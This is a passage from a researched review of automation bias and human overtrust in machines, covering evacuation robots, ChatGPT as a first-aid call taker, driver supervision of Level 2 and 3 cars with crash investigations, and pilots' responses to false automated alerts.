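Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed half the time, but this would have been hard. If a participant is right 72% of the time, the robot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they would agree on about 68% of trials, or eight out of 12. A robot answering at random agrees on about six. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so this small difference was almost the only clue. Participants also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. That belief was mistaken, but they had little means of checking it, and it gave them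 good reason to switch.

The study did not test stress. Participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked, and the researchers write that the task "could not be described as particularly stressful".

### A bleeding mannequin and a chatbot

For *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (2025), Grace, Son and colleagues recruited 25 students and staff at a US university who had no formal first aid training. Each entered a cubicle and found a mannequin with a deep shoulder wound, through which a research assistant pumped fake blood. A phone rang, with ChatGPT playing an emergency call taker. The researchers had told participants they would get no other help. The model was ChatGPT-3, far weaker than current systems, and the researchers had prompted it to keep each reply under 30 words and end with a question.

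Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5. Five participants scored 3 or more. The other 20 failed because they left out at least one of the necessary steps: covering the wound with gauze, pressing firmly, and keeping up the pressure.

ChatGPT's instructions do not suggest that it led the 20 participants who failed astray. It told 19 of them and all five who succeeded to press on the wound, 19 and four to use a cloth, and 14 and four to maintain pressure. Many of those who failed had therefore heard the right instruction but did not carry it out, or did not carry it out well enough, which is closer to following the advice too little than too much. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may also have known more about bleeding than others.

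ChatGPT made mistakes. It suggested moving the patient's body in about half of the sessions and using a tourniquet in a fifth, and both steps can cause harm in the wrong case. In one session, the caller answered "no" when asked whether the patient was conscious and breathing. ChatGPT moved on to the bleeding without asking which of the two she meant, and she did not clarify. Participants never gave ChatGPT a command, and they asked a question in only 11% of their turns, so they had few chances to catch an error.

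Participants who failed trusted ChatGPT about as much as those who succeeded, with average scores of 18.6 and 18 out of 25, and felt just as capable. The study can't show what ChatGPT contributed, because no participant worked alone or with a human dispatcher. Many participants might also have failed with a trained dispatcher on the same voice line.

### Did the emergency make people obey?

People followed a robot that had failed in the smoke-filled building, but not in earlier computer simulations. Starting from this contrast, *The Development of Overtrust*, a later paper on trust in robots, suggests that danger may make people more obedient to machines, which is also the common reading of these studies. But the studies differed in more than danger, since one used a real robot in a real corridor and the others used simulated robots.

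None of the three studies had people do the same task both calm and stressed. They show that people follow machines during a staged emergency, but not whether they would follow them just as readily when calm. The drone and mannequin tasks may also not have been very stressful. Participants in the first aid study reported a moderately high workload, which Grace and colleagues interpret as demanding but not extremely stressful.

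The closest thing to a comparison suggests the opposite. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of a computer maze twice, choosing before each round whether to use a guide robot. In one experiment, 106 people stood to lose a one-dollar bonus if they were slow. In the other, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

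In the bonus version, where money was at stake, 85% of participants chose the robot in the first round, compared with 70% in the emergency version. Many in the emergency version explained that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. Among participants whose robot then failed, half gave it up in the emergency version, compared with 30% in the bonus version, although the bonus group also reported much less trust in it. Participants therefore relied on the robot less when the task was presented as an emergency, and were more likely to give it up after a failure.

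This is only modest evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers ran the two versions as separate experiments, with different-looking robots and different time limits. Participants made their choice before the clock started, and only a game character could die. Still, anyone who cites the smoke-filled building experiment as proof that emergencies cause obedience needs to explain why the emergency in the game had the opposite effect.

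In pilot tests for the same paper, the researchers tried a robot that searched the whole maze except where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped this and several other kinds of failure because people took too long to notice that anything was wrong.

Later work by the same group found that obedience to robots was far from universal. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports an online simulation in which a robot offered to guide people out during an emergency. In some versions the robot had made a mistake earlier, and in some a crowd was running the other way. The robot either led the person to the exit or was one of several that pointed the way from fixed positions. The table gives the share of people who followed.

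| Situation | One robot leads the way | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake alone reduced the share of people who followed the guide robot by 15 percentage points. A crowd alone reduced it by twice as much, and with both, almost no one followed the robot. People in this simulation did weigh the robot's directions against other evidence, and stopped following it when that evidence was strong. The volunteers in the smoke-filled building had exit signs to compare with the robot's directions, but no crowd.

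Wagner also cites the only other test he knew of that used a physical robot with human evacuees. In that test, run by another team, about 12% of the evacuees followed the robot. He says his own laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments have had mixed results, so neither the 100% nor the 12% is a reliable estimate of how many people would follow a robot in a real fire.

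### Authority, politeness and the safety of an experiment

Georgia Tech's researchers surmised that participants followed the robot because it had become an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency. But the set-up had given it authority before any alarm sounded. It carried an official-looking label, and the researchers had asked participants to follow it only minutes before, so those who followed it again may have been obeying the researchers as much as the robot. Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to mislead people.

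Holbrook and colleagues doubt that authority explains their results. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often, which suggests that they trusted its competence and were not just deferring to it. This evidence is indirect, though, because participants rated the robot after the task, when those who had changed their answers on its advice had a motive to see it as intelligent.

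People may also give way out of politeness, since disagreeing with a talking robot is socially awkward. The drone experiments allow a rough test of this. People reversed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a robot that looked human and answered each choice with remarks and gestures, 69% with one that looked like a machine but spoke in the same way, and 65% with one that only displayed its verdict in a text box. Politeness may account for a few percentage points, but not for most of the effect. Nobody has run the same test with a robot in a smoky corridor, where its physical presence might matter more.

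The hardest explanation to rule out is that participants felt safe. Volunteers know that a university won't let them get hurt in a fire, and someone who suspects the smoke is fake can follow the robot just to see what happens. Wagner treats this as a central difficulty of the field. He says the fight-or-flight response, which changes how people make decisions, sets in only when they believe they may be in danger. Ethics boards rightly limit how far researchers can go to create that belief. People in real danger might check the exit signs more carefully, or they might follow the first instruction they get.

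*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may also follow a machine in risky situations partly to share the responsibility. Salatino's military participants felt slightly less responsible when an AI advised them, but that did not measurably change how often they attacked.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations by testing the same building, robot and mistakes with and without the alarm, and adding a group with no robot. If people followed the robot to the dark room just as often without the alarm, stress would have little to do with their choice.

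### Cadets who doubted their robot adviser

One might expect familiarity and open scepticism to protect people from a machine's influence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a command-and-control exercise. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a written dilemma about a war, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They answered first alone, then after their adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and a third time after the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead.

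Many cadets with a robot adviser questioned its right to advise them. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." About half of the cadets kept their original answer after the first recommendation, and hardly any explained their choice as simply following the adviser. After both recommendations, about two-thirds had the same answer they had started with.

This is evidence against blind obedience, but it does not show that scepticism protects people. The robot moved 49% of its cadets towards its first recommendation and the human adviser moved 48%, so the robot was about as persuasive as a person despite the doubts cadets expressed about it. Of the 20 cadets the robot had moved, 18 moved again when its advice changed.

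The dilemma also has no correct answer, so it can't be used to measure a catch rate. A cadet who changes his mind about the value of soldiers' and civilians' lives hasn't missed an error the way someone who walks into a dark storeroom has. As in the pathology study, no group reconsidered the question without advice.

### When following is right

In many emergencies, doing nothing is a larger danger than following wrong instructions. Wagner notes that, after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot that everyone followed to a real exit would have saved time there. It makes sense for an untrained person to follow a machine's instructions when they are better than the available alternatives, which is sometimes the case.

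UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The researchers tested general-purpose AI models on simulated cardiac arrest calls and scored their instructions against a checklist drawn from resuscitation guidelines. On average, the models covered 90% of the basic steps, such as where and how fast to press, but only 70% of the more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The team then built ChatCPR, an AI agent based on training materials for emergency dispatchers, to close those gaps.

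One study compared ChatCPR with human dispatchers using recordings of 12 real emergency calls. ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic steps and 99% of the advanced steps, while the dispatchers covered 85% and 63%. A bystander who overruled ChatCPR on a hunch would probably have done worse. In the terms used for human checks, this would be a false override.

The comparison covered only the instructions. No bystander gave chest compressions while listening to ChatCPR, so the researchers could not measure whether people understood it, how soon they started, how well they did the compressions or whether more patients would have lived. The dispatchers had dealt with live and probably frightened callers, while ChatCPR was tested only on recordings. Scoring by checklist also favors complete instructions, but a panicked caller may do better with three short commands than with a full set. The researchers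 want tests of whether the system works in chaotic settings and is easy to follow.

Nearly everyone who failed on the bleeding mannequin had been told by ChatGPT to press on the wound. A checklist of ChatGPT's instructions would have given it credit for a step that many of them did not perform properly, which is why those tests matter. ChatCPR's scores were nearly perfect, which left almost no errors to catch, so the study does not show what a bystander would do on the rare call when its advice was wrong.

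## Driving: supervising a car that usually drives well

Researchers have been able to use cars to test how people respond when a nearly perfect system makes a rare mistake. They let a car steer and brake almost without error for half an hour, then put an object in the lane that the car does not react to, and watch whether the driver reacts.

### Who has to notice the problem

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. A car using either one alone is at Level 1, and a car using both at once is at Level 2. The driver of a Level 2 car still has to watch the road and step in, without any prompt, whenever the car misses something. Some Level 2 systems, including Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers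 take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, but drivers must still watch the road.

At Level 3, the car does all the driving in limited conditions, and the driver may look away from the road. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a take-over request, a signal for the driver to resume control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop safely on its own. Cars at Levels 4 and 5 don't need a driver to take over.

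A Level 3 driver has to respond to a signal, while a Level 2 driver has to notice the car's error unaided. If a Level 2 car fails to react to an obstacle and the driver also does nothing, the driver has made an omission error. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, argues that engineers should design the two kinds of system separately, because what is unsafe in one may be safe in the other.

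### Eleven seconds on a test track

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track in Sweden. The researchers and participants worked for Volvo Cars, but none of the participants developed automated driving. In two of the experiments, 76 people supervised a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 appeared to drive itself, but a trained driver in the back seat controlled it with a hidden wheel and pedals.

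The researchers told all 76 participants that they had to supervise the car continuously, that it might not handle objects in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. Sixteen participants got written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. A test leader in the back seat triggered reminders on the dashboard when a participant looked away too long or too often. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they took them off for five seconds.

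After 30 minutes in which the system worked well, the lead car swerved out of the lane to reveal a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car. The XC90 neither braked nor gave a warning, which was the system's first failure. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object, so the catch rate for this one error was 72%.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the video to find when each driver reacted. The times below are measured back from the moment the car reached the object.

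| Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The object comes into view over a crest, 206 metres ahead |
| 8 | The lead car hides it again |
| About 7.5 | The typical driver has shown some sign of surprise |
| 3.5 | The lead car starts to leave the lane |
| 2.5 | The object is in full view |
| 1.9 | The typical driver with low trust in the car starts to steer |
| 1.1 | The typical driver with high trust starts to steer |

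Supervision failed after drivers noticed the object but before they decided to act. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, and most had reacted to something ahead more than five seconds before they steered. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, only about half began to steer, and none braked.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no measurable difference. Nine of the 30 people who had to keep their hands on it crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%), and the two groups began steering at about the same time. Drivers reacted about two seconds earlier to the car than to the smaller bag, but they hit the two about equally often.

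The difference between the groups was what they expected the car to do. All 21 drivers who crashed said they had trusted the automation to handle the situation, and nearly all said they had expected it to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to slow down let it get closer to the obstacle before intervening, because the obstacle would also loom larger if the car were about to brake.

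Even among the 46 high-trust drivers, 25 avoided the object. Drivers rated their trust after the event, as in the drone experiments, so the ratings can't establish that trust caused the crashes. The setting was safe, with no other traffic, and the drivers knew they were in a study. This may have made them more willing to wait, as with the volunteers in the smoke-filled building.

Stress wasn't necessary for any of this to happen. The drivers had just spent half an hour with very little to do, and the time pressure began only when the lead car moved aside. By then, most of the drivers who crashed already had the wrong expectation. Nobody measured acute stress in those last few seconds, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it delayed anyone further.

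### A warning before the same event

Pipkorn later repeated the event on the same kind of test track with a simulated Level 3 car. Participants could do other things while the car drove, and after 30 minutes it issued a take-over request, either 18 or 9 seconds before it would have reached the object. No one crashed. Drivers who got the earlier request often braked before the lead car had moved out of the way. A take-over request makes it clear to drivers that they must now act, which was less clear to them after half an hour of near-perfect Level 2 driving.

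A third group in that experiment used only adaptive cruise control, so they steered for themselves and got no take-over request. They didn't crash either, so drivers who had been steering all along evidently didn't need a warning to steer round an obstacle. However, the comparison with the 21 crashes is between separate experiments, and a sample of Volvo employees on a test track can't establish that the risk on a road is zero.

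The researchers could issue the request in time because they had put the object there. At 70 km/h a car covers about 350 metres in 18 seconds and 175 metres in nine, and the object came into view from 206 metres. A car relying on its own sensors would have had to detect the object before the driver could see it to give the earlier request, and almost as soon as it appeared to give the later one. A car that never recognises the obstacle will not issue any request. The remedy works for limits the car can predict, such as the end of a mapped stretch of road, but fails when the car does not detect its own error.

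Even a timely request to take over does not restore a driver's attention at once. Pipkorn gave 30 people four requests each during an hour's drive on public roads. Everyone switched the automation off within 10 seconds. But after 72% of the requests, drivers first looked at the instrument cluster, where the request appeared, and about 5% of participants switched the automation off without having looked ahead. Drivers took around 15 seconds to look at the road as much as they did when driving manually. A carmaker that counts only the time until the driver takes the wheel will therefore underestimate how long a safe handover takes.

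Drivers did worse in earlier simulator studies. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) summarises one in which nearly a quarter of drivers failed to regain control after a request. Pipkorn thinks much of the gap comes from timing. In many simulator studies, the request came as the hazard appeared, so drivers had to find the wheel and pedals while the hazard was closing in. In her experiments, they had done so beforehand. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a similar margin in the United Nations' 2020 draft rules for low-speed Level 3 cars, which gave drivers at least 10 seconds to respond before the car started an automatic fallback manoeuvre.

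### How attention changes over weeks

A half-hour test is weak evidence of how people behave when they commute with the same system. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Volvo S90 saloons to 29 people around Boston for four weeks and filmed them. They compared how often drivers did something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or adjusting the central screen, during ordinary driving and while using Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system.

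Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups: A before the updates, B between them and C after both. The table gives the share of highway driving time that each group spent distracted in this way.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
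| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with the automation than without it, but by the last two weeks their distraction while using Pilot Assist had more than tripled. The increase looks like complacency building up as the car proves reliable, though group B's figure rests on about 36 minutes of driving shared among ten people, and most of the distraction was eating, grooming and similar tasks. For group A, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks was small enough to be chance.

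Drivers in group C were distracted from the start, at about twice the rate with the system on as when driving manually. They drove more than groups A and B, and their introduction to the car had stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups heard mostly about its limits. Their cars also gave more insistent warnings to hold the wheel, which evidently did not keep their attention on the road. Because the groups differed in so many ways, the study can't show which differences mattered, as Reagan and colleagues acknowledge.

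AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) followed 30 people who were new to Level 2 driving for six to eight weeks. They used the automation more than 70% of the time. Over the weeks, the cars issued warnings more often and the drivers did more unrelated tasks. The increase in unrelated tasks occurred whether or not the automation was on, so the researchers did not attribute it to over-reliance. It may just reflect people getting comfortable in a borrowed car.

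The same study found that drivers at first had a higher mental workload with the automation than without it, which suggests they were checking it. After several weeks the workload fell, but only on an easy stretch of highway. Drivers also used the automation less when conditions were demanding. These results are more encouraging than the distraction figures, since drivers seem to keep some sense of when the car needs help. But that sense doesn't protect them from hitting a stationary car on an easy road, where they have learned to relax.

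### Expectations set by training

What drivers are told about a system before using it also affects how they behave. Russell and colleagues, working for the US road-safety regulator, modified a car so that its automatic steering was either basic or capable. They gave 96 people training that described it as one or the other, so the description was wrong in two of the four combinations. Participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they texted, watched a video or just drove. Halfway through the track session, the car either drifted out of its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view.

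People who had heard that the steering was capable had about three times the odds of taking their hands off the wheel on public roads, regardless of the car's actual ability. This estimate is imprecise, and the plausible range runs from no effect to nine times the odds. Training made no detectable difference to how quickly people dealt with the surprise.

Thirteen of the 96 had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in, six seconds after the event began. In nearly all cases where people failed to respond in the usual way, they were watching, and many had their hands on the wheel. With the slow vehicle, several said they wanted to "see what the car would do". This was sometimes reasonable, because the cruise control could slow the car for a moving vehicle. But a driver who waits and sees the car slow down learns to wait, and the next obstacle may be one the car cannot detect.

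After a single surprise on a test track, people looked away from the road slightly less, at least for the rest of the session. The drop was about three percentage points overall and eight when a video was playing. Their trust ratings did not change significantly.

### What crash investigators found

In real crashes, investigators usually find that the driver was not watching the road, which is a simpler failure than the one on the Volvo track. In the US, both the NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examine these crashes. The NTSB makes recommendations, and NHTSA can order recalls.

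The NTSB (2026) reported on two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise switched on. On 24 February 2024, one hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, and the Honda's driver died. On 3 March 2024, another hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered just before impact.

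The details make the role of over-reliance hard to isolate. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation system. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the Ford had alerted the driver twice to watch the road about 30 seconds earlier. The Philadelphia driver was doing 72 mph at night in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB attributed that crash to alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It traced the distraction to over-reliance on the system and misuse of it, but a drunk driver with a phone might have hit the cars without any automation.

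The NTSB asked for federal performance standards, mandatory recording of crash data, better detection of driver distraction, and changes to BlueCruise to curb speeding. Even the newest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the two crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. Ford replied that the investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures. Both claims can be true, because a Level 2 car that misses a stationary vehicle may be working as designed, with the driver expected to intervene.

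NHTSA opened its own inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024. In January 2025 it moved to an engineering analysis of 129,222 vehicles, a step it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, published in February 2026, cited confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019. While developing the system, Ford had learned that some drivers misunderstood its features, stopped watching the road or ignored warnings to take over. Ford said it then improved the graphics and messages and had seen no sign of confusion since the launch.

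Tesla's systems have drawn more investigations. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards to its driver assistance, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight*. In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million cars with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name. In October 2025 it opened another inquiry, into 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. Fourteen of these involved crashes, which injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2025). To prevent such violations, the driver has to stop the car from doing something wrong, a different task from noticing that it has failed to brake. A car about to run a red light looks for some seconds like one that is about to stop.

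The driver can also be the one who makes the error, as in a recent crash in Texas. Campbell (2026) reported in July, in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving before the car struck a house. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and that a 76-year-old woman in the house died. Letting the driver override the car protects against the car's mistakes but does not prevent the driver's own.

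*NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 24 September 2026) reports a new inquiry into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. In all five crashes the car hit a stopped vehicle, as in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Russell and colleagues describe a 2012 simulator study that suggests why drivers might be slow to step in. People who had repeatedly seen cruise control brake behind a slowing car came to expect it to brake for a car that had already stopped. Braking for a stopped car may be a different problem for the system, even though it looks like the same skill to the driver.

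These cases aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Ford had reported 32 crashes with its automation suspected to be on between 2021 and early 2026, and drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026, according to Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Dividing the crashes by the miles would make the system look safer than it is, because US rules don't require these cars to record crash data, so manufacturers can miss crashes, and the miles come from highways, where driving is easier. Ford says its system is safer than unassisted driving when drivers pay attention, but whether they do is in dispute.

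Drivers often get the blame for such crashes. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that this is often unfair, because a supervising driver, like Bainbridge's plant operators, can't regain awareness of the situation in a few seconds. The argument fits the Volvo drivers, who were sober and watching the road, far better than the driver in Philadelphia.

### Following the navigation

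When drivers supervising a Level 2 car make a mistake, it is usually to do nothing, so the task is a poor match for obeying a machine's order. Following a navigation device is a closer match, because the driver carries out its instructions, often with contrary evidence in plain view. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error, the kind that Elek's planned experiment is meant to provoke.

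In September 2022 Philip Paxson died when he drove off a collapsed bridge at night in Hickory, North Carolina. His family sued Google the following year, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across the bridge and that people had already reported the error to the company. There were no barriers at the edge, so he may have had almost no sign that the directions were wrong until it was too late. Trusting a map that is nearly always right is sensible until the road doesn't match it, and calling this over-reliance requires showing that the driver could have seen the mismatch in time.

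Such accidents provide little evidence about the effects of stress. A lost or late driver may be under some time pressure, but most wrong turns happen on ordinary trips, and a driver who doubts the route can usually stop and check. News reports and lawsuits also leave out the many drivers who saw the "road closed" sign and ignored the device.

### What driver monitoring can and cannot detect

Carmakers monitor drivers mainly with steering-column sensors that detect force on the wheel and cameras that track the eyes and head. Tesla drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that the car told them to put their hands on the wheel when they were already there, because a resting hand may apply too little force. The NTSB found the opposite error in Ford's cameras, which missed glances away from the road.

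Regulators' rules mostly cover what these sensors can measure. Under a 2017 UN regulation that applied in Europe, a Level 2 car had to show a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and add a sound after 30, while most US states had no specific ban on hands-free driving. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 extends the checks to distraction, requiring carmakers to fit a distraction-warning system to new models from July 2024 and to every new car from July 2026.

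Such rules address the kind of failure seen in San Antonio, where the driver was looking elsewhere. They would not have helped most of the 21 people who crashed on the Volvo track, who would have passed a gaze check at the critical moment. Those holding the wheel would have passed a hands check too. Cameras cannot directly measure whether drivers understand that they have to act, which Victor and colleagues conclude is the main part of engagement.

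Monitoring could still pick up signs of trouble earlier in a drive. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise an analysis of the same drivers' behaviour in the 30 minutes before the event. Drivers who looked at the road too little, stared too fixedly at its centre, or responded slowly to reminders were more likely to crash. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. A car could use these signs to decide that a driver is no longer engaged in the task, and then slow down or end the assistance. However, the patterns come from only 21 crashes, and the researchers identified them afterwards. Nobody knows how many attentive drivers such a system would wrongly flag.

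Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to take hold of the wheel, and these drivers coped better when the car then drifted out of its lane. Hands on the wheel may also help when a car steers the wrong way, since the driver can resist by reflex. The Volvo result applies to an obstacle straight ahead, so it does not prove that having hands on the wheel never matters.

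For that obstacle, Victor and colleagues say carmakers must build either a car that doesn't depend on the driver or one that the driver cannot mistake for more than an assistant. The second choice may require less precise lane keeping, which Pipkorn and colleagues suggest would make drivers steer more often and trust the car less. The drivers with cruise control alone, who had to steer all the time, avoided the object without being warned.

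Carmakers have a commercial reason to do the opposite, because customers prefer a car that steers smoothly and seldom hands back control. During the Boston study, a Volvo update kept the automatic steering on in places where it used to cut out, such as tunnels and curves. It also let drivers turn the wheel further before the system switched off, so that they could steer along with it. Shared steering is a plausible way to keep people involved in a capable car, but the drivers' habits, mileage and training changed at the same time as the software, so Reagan and colleagues could not tell whether it worked.

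## Aviation: pilots and controllers working with automated advice

Pilots should be harder to mislead than drivers. Airlines train them on each type of aircraft and test them regularly, and two pilots normally share a cockpit with several instruments they can use to check the same information. In the 1990s, a group of psychologists began testing whether pilots would use those instruments when a computer alert was wrong.

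### A false fire alert

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits fly simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire.

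Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. This was a commission error by their own standard. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Their choice was defensible, since ignoring a real fire could be far worse than losing one engine for the rest of a flight. A single false alert is also weak evidence of how often pilots would catch other kinds of errors. The result is striking mainly because the pilots knew what to check and believed they should check it.

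Some pilots seem to have believed that they had checked for other signs of fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots in these experiments "remembered" seeing several such signs, none of which had been present, and used them to justify the shutdown. The alert may have led them to misread the instruments at the time, or they may never have looked and formed the false memory later. Either way, a crew's account of what it checked is poor evidence that it checked those things.

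Aviation Today also mentions a separate experiment with a comparison group. Among crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

Experience did not protect the pilots from automation bias. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a review for the FAA, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) note that the more experienced professionals in the original work showed more of it. They also cite a 1994 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on a system after it had failed. By contrast, among the pathologists who estimated tumour cells, the more experienced ones moved less towards the AI's answer. This may be because the pathologists had years of practice at the judgement itself and little with that AI, whereas veteran pilots have also had years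 of seeing cockpit systems get things right.

### What an aid adds and what it costs

All the pilots had the alerting system, so their trials could not show whether people miss more events with an aid than without one. Skitka, in *Automation*, tested this with 80 undergraduates, who used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told participants that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was not always right.

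Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and only one person followed none.

Yet the group with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the group without it, so the total score did not show the new errors the aid had introduced.

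These students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Students who saw the aid as a way to hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. These correlations come from a questionnaire filled in after the task, so they can't show whether the beliefs or the behavior came first.

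In a second experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs, with the second person acting as co-pilot. The pairs made as many errors as the people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help, and neither did telling participants they must check every one. Explaining how people over-rely on such aids cut the number of wrong instructions participants followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

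The pairs were students with no crew training, whereas airline pilots learn to challenge each other. The co-pilot was also busy with multiplication problems meant to stand in for radio and navigation work. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA experiment with pairs of pilots also found automation bias, but it did not test pilots flying alone, so it could not show whether a second pilot reduced the bias.

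### Making people answer for their decisions

If people check less because they feel less responsible, holding them accountable should make them check more. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu summarise an experiment that found this effect in students. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds and verified more of the aid's output. Their responses were no slower, so the extra checking took little time in that task.

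The researchers tried hard to make one group of airline pilots feel more accountable than another. They told the first group that they would monitor and evaluate how the pilots used the automated systems, and would ask them to justify it in an interview. For the second group, they switched off the monitors, turned the camera away and said the recording computer had broken down. The two groups performed about equally well.

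However, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer omission errors, whichever group they were in. Mosier and colleagues conclude that accountability has to come from the pilot's own attitude and the airline's culture. That is possible, but conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Professional pilots may also arrive with such a strong sense of responsibility that an experimenter can add little to it.

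### What later experiments changed

Later work supports the basic finding but shows that pilots' compliance with alerts depends on how reliable the alerts have been. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the researchers made the display more prone to false alerts, the students complied with it less and tracked better, presumably because they gave the alerts less attention. This "cry wolf" effect could lead to under-reliance when a warning is real.

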